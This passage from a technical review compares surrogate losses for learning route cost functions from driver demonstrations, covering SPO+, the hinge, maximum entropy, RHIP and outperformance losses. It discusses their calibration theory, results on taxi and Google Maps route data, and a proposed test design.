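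Fluri and colleagues prove in general that a small enough error is safe when the data cover every possible choice, but that for any fixed error there are data distributions under which the regret can be high. Collecting more balanced data may not help. If a map has 1,000 bad routes with no edges in common, at least one of them accounts for no more than 0.1 per cent of the data, and the model may be badly wrong about that route. Fluri and colleagues also find similar problems when training penalises policies that move away from a reference policy.

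Demonstrations have especially poor coverage, because good drivers avoid bad roads. The surrogates in the previous sections partly make up for this by comparing the demonstrated path with the alternatives on each training map. If the learned cost of the forest track on a training map is far too low, the hinge loss and the log-likelihood loss both increase, even though nobody drove it. Neither loss penalizes a wrong cost for a feature that appears on no training map. If no training map has a ford, a penalty on the weights leaves the ford's weight at zero, and the planner may choose a route through a river.

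### When past costs are on record

A delivery company that cares only about travel time can record the actual time on every road segment each day. It then has past cost vectors c, not just past routes, and can calculate the regret of any plan for those days. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2022) study this problem in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*. The regret is still piecewise constant in the predicted costs ĉ, so they replace it with a convex surrogate, the SPO+ loss:

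S(ĉ, c) = the largest value of c·y − 2ĉ·y over all paths y, plus 2ĉ·y*(c) − c·y*(c)

Here y*(c) is the best path under the recorded costs. Substituting the planned path ŷ for y gives the regret plus 2(ĉ·y*(c) − ĉ·ŷ). This is at least the regret, because ŷ is the cheapest path under ĉ. The SPO+ loss is therefore an upper bound on regret.

The surrogate loss is also calibrated under some conditions. When costs are uncertain, the plan with the lowest expected cost is the lowest-cost path under their mean c̄, so training should end at ĉ = c̄ or at other costs with the same best path. The slope of the loss is 2[y*(c) − y*(2ĉ − c)]. At ĉ = c̄, the vector 2ĉ − c is the reflection of c through the mean. If the costs are distributed symmetrically around their mean, this reflection has the same distribution as c, so the average slope is zero and c̄ minimises the expected loss.

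Elmachtoub and Grigas prove consistency when this symmetry condition holds, the cost distribution is continuous, the mean costs have a unique best path, and some technical conditions are met. Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, bound the calibration function for suitable symmetric distributions. Their bound is quadratic in ε when the feasible set is a polytope, as it is for paths, and linear when the set is strongly convex.

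Applying SPO+ to demonstrations alone requires making up the edge costs, since demonstrations don't include them. An obvious choice is to assign 0 to every edge on the demonstrated path and 1 to every other edge. The cost of each path is then its mismatch, and SPO+ becomes the structured hinge loss with learned costs 2ĉ. Maximum margin planning is therefore SPO+ with mismatch in place of the true cost.

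The calibration results do not apply here, because the invented costs are not symmetric about their mean. On Map 1, the route costs are (0, 4, 4), (4, 0, 4) or (4, 4, 0), and their mean is (2.40, 2.72, 2.88). Reflecting (0, 4, 4) through this mean gives (4.80, 1.44, 1.76), which no demonstration produces. Even if the results did apply, they would concern only mismatch.

No other surrogate can solve this problem when drivers have different cost functions, because demonstrations don't show how strongly each driver prefers her route. Suppose that on Map 1, the drivers who take A or B would lose 1 minute on any other route, while those who take C would lose 10. The average regret is 0.32 × 1 + 0.28 × 10 = 3.12 minutes if everyone follows A, 3.20 for B and only 0.72 for C. If every driver would instead lose 1 minute on any other route, A is best, with an average regret of 0.60. The demonstrations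 are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only demonstrations must choose the wrong route in at least one of them.

### What optimal choices reveal

When a single cost function explains every choice, demonstrations do limit the regret. Besbes and colleagues show that the limit depends on the angle θ between the weights w that the planner uses and the true weights w*. Let D be the planned path's feature totals minus the best path's. Since the planned path is cheapest under w, w·D is at most zero, so D points at least 90 degrees away from w. It therefore points at least 90° − θ away from w*, and if θ is below 90 degrees,

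regret = w*·D ≤ ‖w*‖ × ‖D‖ × sin θ

In the toll example from the section on direct training, optimal choices in two contexts are consistent with any value of a euro between 0.5 and 2 minutes. The corresponding weight vectors span an angle of 36.9 degrees. The direction midway between the two extremes values a euro at 1 minute and is at most 18.4 degrees from the true direction, so the sine of the angle between them is at most 0.32. Planning with either extreme instead could give a sine as large as 0.60.

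In higher dimensions, this direction is the circumcenter, the axis of the narrowest round cone that contains all the consistent weights. It generally differs from the incenter, the direction farthest from ties. Besbes and colleagues prove that planning with the circumcenter limits the worst-case regret to the sine of the cone's half-angle, in units where the true weights and the differences between feature totals have length at most 1. They also show that for any half-angle, some set of consistent weights allows no better guarantee.

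The regret can still be large. Suppose the driver values a euro at 2 minutes, and a toll road saves 14 minutes for €14. A planner that values a euro at 1 minute rates the toll road and the free road equally. If it chooses the toll road, the regret is 14 minutes.

Choosing the circumcentre works poorly over a long series of trips. It can lie on the boundary of the consistent set, so an unfavourable trip can cause substantial regret while ruling out almost no weights. In the worst case this happens on every trip, and total regret grows in proportion to the number of trips. Besbes and colleagues avoid this by enclosing the consistent set in a slightly larger, better-shaped cone and planning with that cone's axis. Total regret over T trips is then at most of order d⁴ ln T for d weights, even if an adversary chooses the trips.

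### Demonstrators who make mistakes

All of this fails if a driver's choice is a mistake, because the set of consistent weights may exclude the true ones or be empty. Outperformance inverse optimization, introduced in the previous section, only asks for a plan that is at least as good as the demonstration on every component. Kitaoka trains for this with the outperformance suboptimality loss, which in terms of costs is

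S(w, y) = (lowest w·F(y′) over paths y′ that are at least as good as y on every component) − (lowest w·F(y′) over all paths)

This loss is zero exactly when some minimum-cost path is at least as good as the demonstration on every component. The first term of the ordinary suboptimality loss is the cost of the demonstrated path itself.

Suppose a driver chooses a route that takes 25 minutes and costs €3. The alternatives are 20 minutes for €2, 18 minutes for €8 and 30 minutes for free. The 20-minute route is faster and cheaper than the driver's, so the driver's route never has the lowest weighted sum of time and money when both weights are positive. If a euro is worth v minutes, the new loss is zero for every v between 1/3 and 5, where the 20-minute route has the lowest weighted sum.

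The ordinary loss is never zero here. If the weight of time is fixed at 1, the loss is smallest at v = 1/3, where the 20-minute and 18-minute routes cost the same. If the two weights have to add up to 1, it is smallest at v = 5, where the 20-minute route and the free one cost the same. The learned v therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, and in both cases the tie means that the planner may return a route that is worse than the driver's on one component.

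The new loss is not convex. For each demonstration, it is the smallest of several suboptimality losses, one for each path that is at least as good as the demonstrated one. One of Kitaoka's algorithms alternates between choosing the best such path at the current weights and solving the resulting convex problem. It stops after finitely many rounds if it solves each convex problem exactly, but it may not find the global minimum. On a road network, finding the best such path is also harder than ordinary planning, because the path must stay within an upper limit on each component. This constrained shortest-path problem is NP-hard in general.

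For weights that give a unique cheapest path of the required kind in all n training contexts, Kitaoka proves that the chance of failure on a new one is at most

(2/n) × [d log₂(2enκ²/d) + log₂(2/β)]

with probability at least 1 − β. Here κ is the largest number of different solutions that the planner can return in one context. With three components, 1,000 demonstrations, κ = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the bound is about 20 per cent. The number of possible paths can grow exponentially with the size of the map, which would add a term that grows with map size.

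In Kitaoka's experiments, the new loss gave better results than the ordinary one in 14 of 15 comparisons across five problems. The gain was largest on knapsack problems where the demonstrations were optimal solutions with some components randomly made worse. With a simple subgradient method, the new loss outperformed every demonstration in 76 to 98 per cent of runs, depending on the number of components, compared with at most 16 per cent for the ordinary loss. But these figures are for the training contexts, and none of the problems involved routes.

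There may also be no nonnegative weights, other than all zeros, that bring the loss to zero. Suppose a driver can choose between 20 minutes for €10, 30 minutes for €4 and 28 minutes for €6, and takes the last. Neither of the other options is better on both time and price, but under any such weights one of them has a lower weighted sum than the driver's choice. That choice may still be reasonable under a nonlinear cost function.

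When the method succeeds, its plan is at least as good as the demonstration on every component, so it costs no more than the demonstration under any nonnegative true weights. It may still be far from the best plan. In the four-route example, the 20-minute route has a regret of 1.4 minutes if v is really 0.1, and of 6 minutes if v is 8. The driver's own route has regrets of 6.5 and 19 minutes in the same two cases.

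A loss of zero therefore does not identify the true weights. Kitaoka proves that for a certain class of feasible sets, equal weights on all components reach zero loss whatever the demonstrations are. In the four-route example, every v between 1/3 and 5 fits equally well. Another trip on which the driver can pay a toll to save time, at a rate between those values, could narrow the range, but only if the driver does not also make a mistake on that trip.

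## Measured comparisons on route data

Nobody knows the true cost function behind a recorded trip, so researchers working with real routes usually judge a surrogate by how closely the planned paths match trips held back from training. A fair comparison keeps the demonstrations, cost class and decoding rule the same and changes only the training loss. It also requires demonstrators who disagree, which the Warcraft maps lack.

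### Early tests on terrain and taxi routes

Ratliff and colleagues tested maximum margin planning in 2006 on overhead maps, with the squared hinge as the training loss and A* as the planner. In one experiment, the features came from the colours of a satellite image. The planner followed roads in a separate part of the map after training on a single path along a road, and it kept to the trees after training on a single path through trees. In another experiment, a helicopter's laser scan supplied features such as elevation and reflectance. The planned paths in new regions often matched the expert's, and those that didn't still kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass.

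Most of these results are pictures. The only quantitative comparison is a graph of the loss on held-out maps, with no numbers in the text. It compares maximum margin planning with a regression trained on regions that a person had labelled as low, medium or high cost. The regression had a clearly higher loss, even though that person had already seen the cost maps from maximum margin planning. A next-step classifier had a higher loss still. The experiment supports learning costs from paths, but it gives no reason to prefer the hinge loss to other surrogates, because it did not test any others.

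Ziebart and colleagues made that comparison in 2008, using GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks. After they discarded trips that were too short, cyclic or noisy, about 1,850 remained for training and 7,403 for testing. They compared the hinge and the maximum-entropy log-likelihood with the action-based model, the turn-by-turn model they had criticised for splitting probability unequally between equally costly routes. The learned costs were linear in features of the road segments and turns. As a baseline, they planned the fastest route from road speeds alone.

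| Model | Returned path | Distance shared with the driver | Trips at least 90% shared | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road speeds | Fastest | 72.4% | 43.1% | None |
| Hinge | Cheapest | 75.3% | 46.6% | None |
| Action-based | Most probable | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Action-based | Cheapest | 77.7% | 50.8% | None |
| Maximum entropy | Most probable, which is also the cheapest | **78.8%** | **53.0%** | **−6.85** |

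The log-likelihood beat the hinge by 6.4 percentage points on trips with at least 90 per cent of the distance shared. That gap is nearly eight standard errors, even without accounting for the fact that both models were tested on the same trips. Its direction fits the theory that the hinge performs poorly when drivers disagree. But the study did not measure how often drivers disagreed, so it cannot show that disagreement caused the gap.

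The two action-based rows use the same learned weights and differ only in the decoding rule. Planning on the costs did slightly better than returning the most probable path, but the difference in the 90 per cent measure is only about 28 trips.

Only two models have both a log-probability and a path score, and the maximum-entropy model is better on both. But the log-probabilities are not fully comparable, because restricting the maximum-entropy model to reasonably good paths leaves more probability for each of those paths. Ziebart and colleagues describe the log-probability in the text as an average over training paths, but in the table's caption as an average over withheld paths.

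### An algorithm that contains three of the losses

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* repeated the comparison in 2023 on a much larger data set. It also introduced receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), an algorithm that includes the hinge, the action-based loss and the log-likelihood as special cases. The horizon H sets how many turns ahead the model treats the driver's choices as random.

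1. Run Dijkstra's algorithm to find the lowest cost v(s) from every position s to the goal.
2. Replace each v(s) with −log of the sum of exp(−(c + v(s′))) over the possible next positions s′, where c is the cost of moving there. Repeat this H times.
3. Build a policy that chooses its first H turns at random, with probabilities from these values, and then follows the cheapest path.
4. Run this policy from each position along the demonstrated path. Adjust the costs to make the driver's actual turns more probable.

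With a horizon of H = 0, the policy follows the lowest-cost path. The contributions from the intermediate positions cancel, leaving the demonstrated path minus the planned one. If the planner uses the margin-adjusted costs, this difference is the gradient of the structured hinge. H = 1 gives the action-based model, and an unlimited horizon gives the maximum-entropy log-likelihood.

Suppose the three routes on Map 2 have equal costs. With a horizon H of 1 or 2, the model at the start scores the shared road only by its cheapest continuation, so it gives route A a probability of one half. With H = 3, the score includes both bridges that the shared road leads to, and A's probability falls to one third.

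The Google team compared the losses in nine metropolitan areas, including Bekasi and Syracuse. The average driving trip was 9.7 km long and covered about 100 road segments. The team split the trips by date, so the held-out trips are new but mostly use the same roads as the training trips. It tried four classes of cost function: a linear function, a neural network, a separate parameter for every edge, and the last two combined. Training started from a hand-tuned cost function, the predicted travel time plus penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The team then planned the lowest-cost paths under each method's learned costs.

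The first four columns of figures below give the share of held-out driving routes that the planner matched exactly. The last three give the negative log-likelihood of those routes.

| Cost class | Hinge | Action-based | Maximum entropy | RHIP | Action-based loss | Maximum-entropy loss | RHIP loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 42.4% | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.5% | 3.933 | 4.441 | 3.930 |
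| Neural network | 42.4% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 46.3% | 3.621 | 3.729 | 3.590 |
| Parameter per edge | 48.5% | 49.0% | 49.2% | 49.3% | 26.840 | 26.749 | 26.748 |
| Network and parameter per edge | 46.8% | 49.9% | 50.1% | **50.3%** | 2.970 | 2.889 | **2.881** |

### Where the hinge fell short

The hinge loss had the lowest match rate in every cost class, both for cars and in a separate data set for mopeds and other two-wheelers. It trailed the maximum-entropy loss by 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points. With 360,000 held-out trips, the standard error of such a difference is about 0.12 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

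For cars, the hand-tuned cost function matched 42.7 per cent of routes. The linear and neural cost functions started from it and matched slightly fewer after training on the hinge loss. Intersection over union fell more, from 0.682 to 0.653.

Adding a neural network to the per-edge parameters lowered the hinge's match rate for cars from 48.5 to 46.8 per cent but raised the other methods' rates. The combined model can represent everything that the per-edge parameters can, so a lack of flexibility cannot explain the drop. If the minimum of the hinge risk is in the wrong place, the drop could occur because a more flexible model can get closer to it. Overfitting or poor optimisation of the combined model could also explain the drop.

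The methods in the experiment also differed in more than their loss. Maximum margin planning used a fixed bias slightly larger than the margin, presumably a constant cost added to each edge to keep costs positive after the margin is subtracted. The likelihood methods had no such constant. If the bias remained when the planner produced the test routes, it favoured routes with fewer edges.

The cost class mattered at least as much as the loss. For both cars and two-wheelers, a hinge-trained model with per-edge parameters matched more routes than any likelihood-trained model without them. Per-edge parameters can correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the data marked a road as private property because of a gate that is never closed, and the per-edge model learned to cancel the resulting cost. A linear function of general road features cannot correct this error, whichever loss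 is used, without also changing the cost of roads that really are private.

In the Google Maps comparison, the maximum-entropy model did not show the clear advantage over the action-based model that was reported in 2008. The action-based model matched more routes in five of the eight comparisons across cars and two-wheelers. Convergence problems may have hurt the maximum-entropy model's results, since its sum over paths diverges when edge costs are too low, and the loss showed large spikes when costs came close to zero. RHIP with a finite horizon does not have this problem. With a horizon of 10, it produced the best routes and trained 70 per cent faster than the original maximum-entropy algorithm.

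RHIP's match rate was only 0.23 percentage points higher than the next-best method's for driving and 0.18 points higher for two-wheelers (p = 0.051 and 0.122). Neither gain meets the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, although the team calls both significant. The team later trained RHIP on 110 million trips worldwide, where it matched 49.6 per cent of car routes, compared with 42.8 per cent for the hand-tuned costs. That run did not include the other losses.

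### Does a lower likelihood loss mean better routes?

Within a cost class, ranking the three likelihood-based methods by likelihood gives the same order as ranking them by route match in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is the linear model for two-wheelers, where the action-based method's loss is only 0.001 lower than RHIP's, and RHIP's route match is 0.1 points higher. However, the losses are not directly comparable across methods, because each method computes the likelihood under its own model of the driver.

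The agreement between loss and matched routes does not hold across cost classes. For cars, the per-edge model's loss is about 26.7, roughly seven times the neural network's, but it matches at least 2.8 points more routes under every likelihood-based method.

Such a result is possible partly because rescaling the costs changes the loss but not the planned route. Suppose 70 per cent of drivers take the lower-cost of two routes. If the cost gap is 0.85, the expected loss is 0.61 nats, the lowest possible. If the gap is 20, the planner returns the same route, but the loss is 6.0 nats. A few trips can also dominate the average. If one trip in twenty crosses an edge whose cost is too high by 480, those trips alone add 24 nats to the average loss. Wrong penalties like the one in Nottingham could have this effect on roads with too few training trips to correct them, although the team does not say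 what caused the high values. Both effects are consistent with calibration theory, which guarantees good plans when the excess surrogate risk is small but does not imply that plans are bad when it is large.

Exact match is also the metric most favourable to the likelihood, because the most probable route is the best plan when only exact matches count. Intersection over union gives credit for partial overlap, and a lower loss did not always improve it. Under maximum-entropy training for cars, replacing the linear function with a neural network lowered the loss from 4.44 to 3.73 and raised the match rate by 0.2 points, but intersection over union fell from 0.694 to 0.686. One possible cause is that the network more often chose a popular route that shares little with the alternatives, as the log-likelihood does on Map 2. The convergence problems are another possible cause, since the other two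 likelihood-based methods show almost no such drop.

A smaller experiment with a single training loss shows a similar pattern. In the Milton Keynes study, Wulfmeier and colleagues compared a hand-made cost map with three networks trained on the maximum-entropy loss. They scored each on 1,000 held-out trajectories by the likelihood loss and by the distance between demonstrated and sampled paths. They also set a cost threshold just strict enough to reject every artificial path through an obstacle and counted how many demonstrated paths it wrongly rejected.

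| Cost function | Likelihood loss | Distance to sampled paths | Demonstrated paths rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 78.13 | 0.284 | 44.1% |
| Standard network | 69.35 | 0.221 | 47.1% |
| Network with pooling | 69.73 | 0.230 | 100% |
| Multi-scale network | **65.39** | **0.200** | **20.6%** |

The likelihood loss and the distance rank the four cost functions identically, but the rejection rate ranks them differently. The hand-made map has the highest loss, yet it rejects fewer good paths than two of the networks. The rankings can differ because the rejection threshold compares costs between different maps, while the likelihood compares only paths with the same start and goal. For example, adding 10 to the cost of every path on one map leaves the likelihood unchanged but could push all of those paths over the threshold.

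Even the link between likelihood and distance depends on the data. When the researchers misaligned one of the laser scanners, the multi-scale network had the same loss (69.35) as the standard network with correct alignment, but its paths were farther from the demonstrations (0.267 compared with 0.221).

### From one cost function to many

Some researchers have tried to explain why drivers differ instead of looking for a better loss for a single cost function. Kim and colleagues' 2026 model uses recorded features of the driver and the traffic. In 2025, Lahoud and colleagues instead inferred a distribution of cost functions from the routes themselves, testing their method on 2,500 ship routes around Denmark and 101,344 taxi routes in San Francisco.

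The model with a distribution over cost functions is compared with its closest baseline, which has a single cost function with random noise. Both models train on the perturbed-planner loss and produce routes with Dijkstra's algorithm. For the most frequent pair of start and goal in each data set, the test compares how often the generated and recorded routes use each edge. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of frequencies are identical. On the taxi data, the divergence was 0.439 with a single cost function and 0.289 with a distribution. On the ship data, it was 0.164 and 0.141, respectively.

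The improvement suggests that one noisy cost function describes a varied group of drivers poorly, at least for the single start and goal tested in each data set. It isn't evidence that either surrogate is better, because the two models share a loss. In the ship data, one source of variety may be width. Some of the inferred cost functions associated with wider ships produce routes that avoid the Øresund strait and take the longer way through the Great Belt, although the model had no data on width. Recording the width might therefore lower the lowest attainable mismatch, as recording the hour did on Map 2.

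The comparison scores a population of routes, not a single plan. Edge frequencies are still what a planner needs to plan on the edge marginals, so an obvious next step would be to measure the mismatch of the path such a planner returns.

### What a decisive test would record

Researchers might be able to separate the explanations above by training a cost function with each surrogate on the same trips, with the same cost class, starting costs and amount of tuning. They would then calculate every loss for each cost function on held-out contexts. This is possible even for a cost function trained with the hinge loss, because any set of costs defines an exponential path model as long as the sum over paths is finite. Before calculating each loss, they should multiply all the costs by the constant that minimises that loss on a separate validation set. Otherwise a badly scaled cost function could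 look like a bad planner, as may have happened with the per-edge model.

Measuring how often one path dominates requires repeated trips between the same start and goal, because we can infer very little about this from existing match rates. The best match rate for cars in the Google Maps study was 50.3 per cent, so the most popular route in a context has an average probability of at least 0.503. Let D be the share of trips in contexts where one route has a probability of at least one half. The average cannot exceed D + (1 − D)/2, so D is at least 2 × 0.503 − 1, or 0.6 per cent. The same calculation for two-wheelers gives 11 per cent. The true shares could be anywhere between these figures and nearly 100 per cent.

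With fifty trips in a context, the researchers could estimate the top route's share with a standard error of about seven percentage points. They could then compare the hinge and the log-likelihood separately in contexts with and without a dominant path. If the theory explains the hinge's poor results, most of the gap between the two losses should appear where no path dominates. A gap of the same size everywhere would suggest that the optimiser, the per-edge bias or the cost class is the cause. Repeated trips would also let the researchers estimate the lowest attainable mismatch, and therefore the excess risk.

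The Google data come from people using the app's navigation mode, so many were probably following a route the app had suggested. This would make one path dominate more often than it does among unguided drivers and make the demonstrations agree more with the existing cost function.

Exact ties are unlikely after finitely many training steps, but near-ties can cause the same problems. For each context, the test should record the cost gap between the planned path and the lowest-cost path that differs substantially from it, and the best and worst mismatch among paths within a small tolerance of the minimum cost. Training several times from different random starts would show whether the planned route changes when the loss barely does. On contexts like Map 1, the hinge loss should produce small gaps and unstable routes.

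Experiments should also compare routes planned on each trained model's learned costs with routes planned on its edge marginals, scoring both by exact match and path mismatch. For models trained with the log-likelihood, theory predicts that planning on the marginals lowers the mismatch when popular routes overlap, though it may also reduce exact matches. Neither the taxi study nor the Google Maps study included this comparison.

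Even a test like this would not show whether a model has learned what drivers want. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of route and activity models, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) argue that held-out trips measure prediction only for the population, network and choices in the data. They think testing whether a method recovers preferences requires interventions or data with known parameters. Researchers could produce such data by simulating imperfect drivers with a known cost function on the same road network, and then measure true-cost regret for every surrogate. For real drivers, the review's core checks on a route-choice model include the response to tolls and road closures. Researchers could freeze the trained models before a planned closure and compare their routes with the ones drivers take during it.
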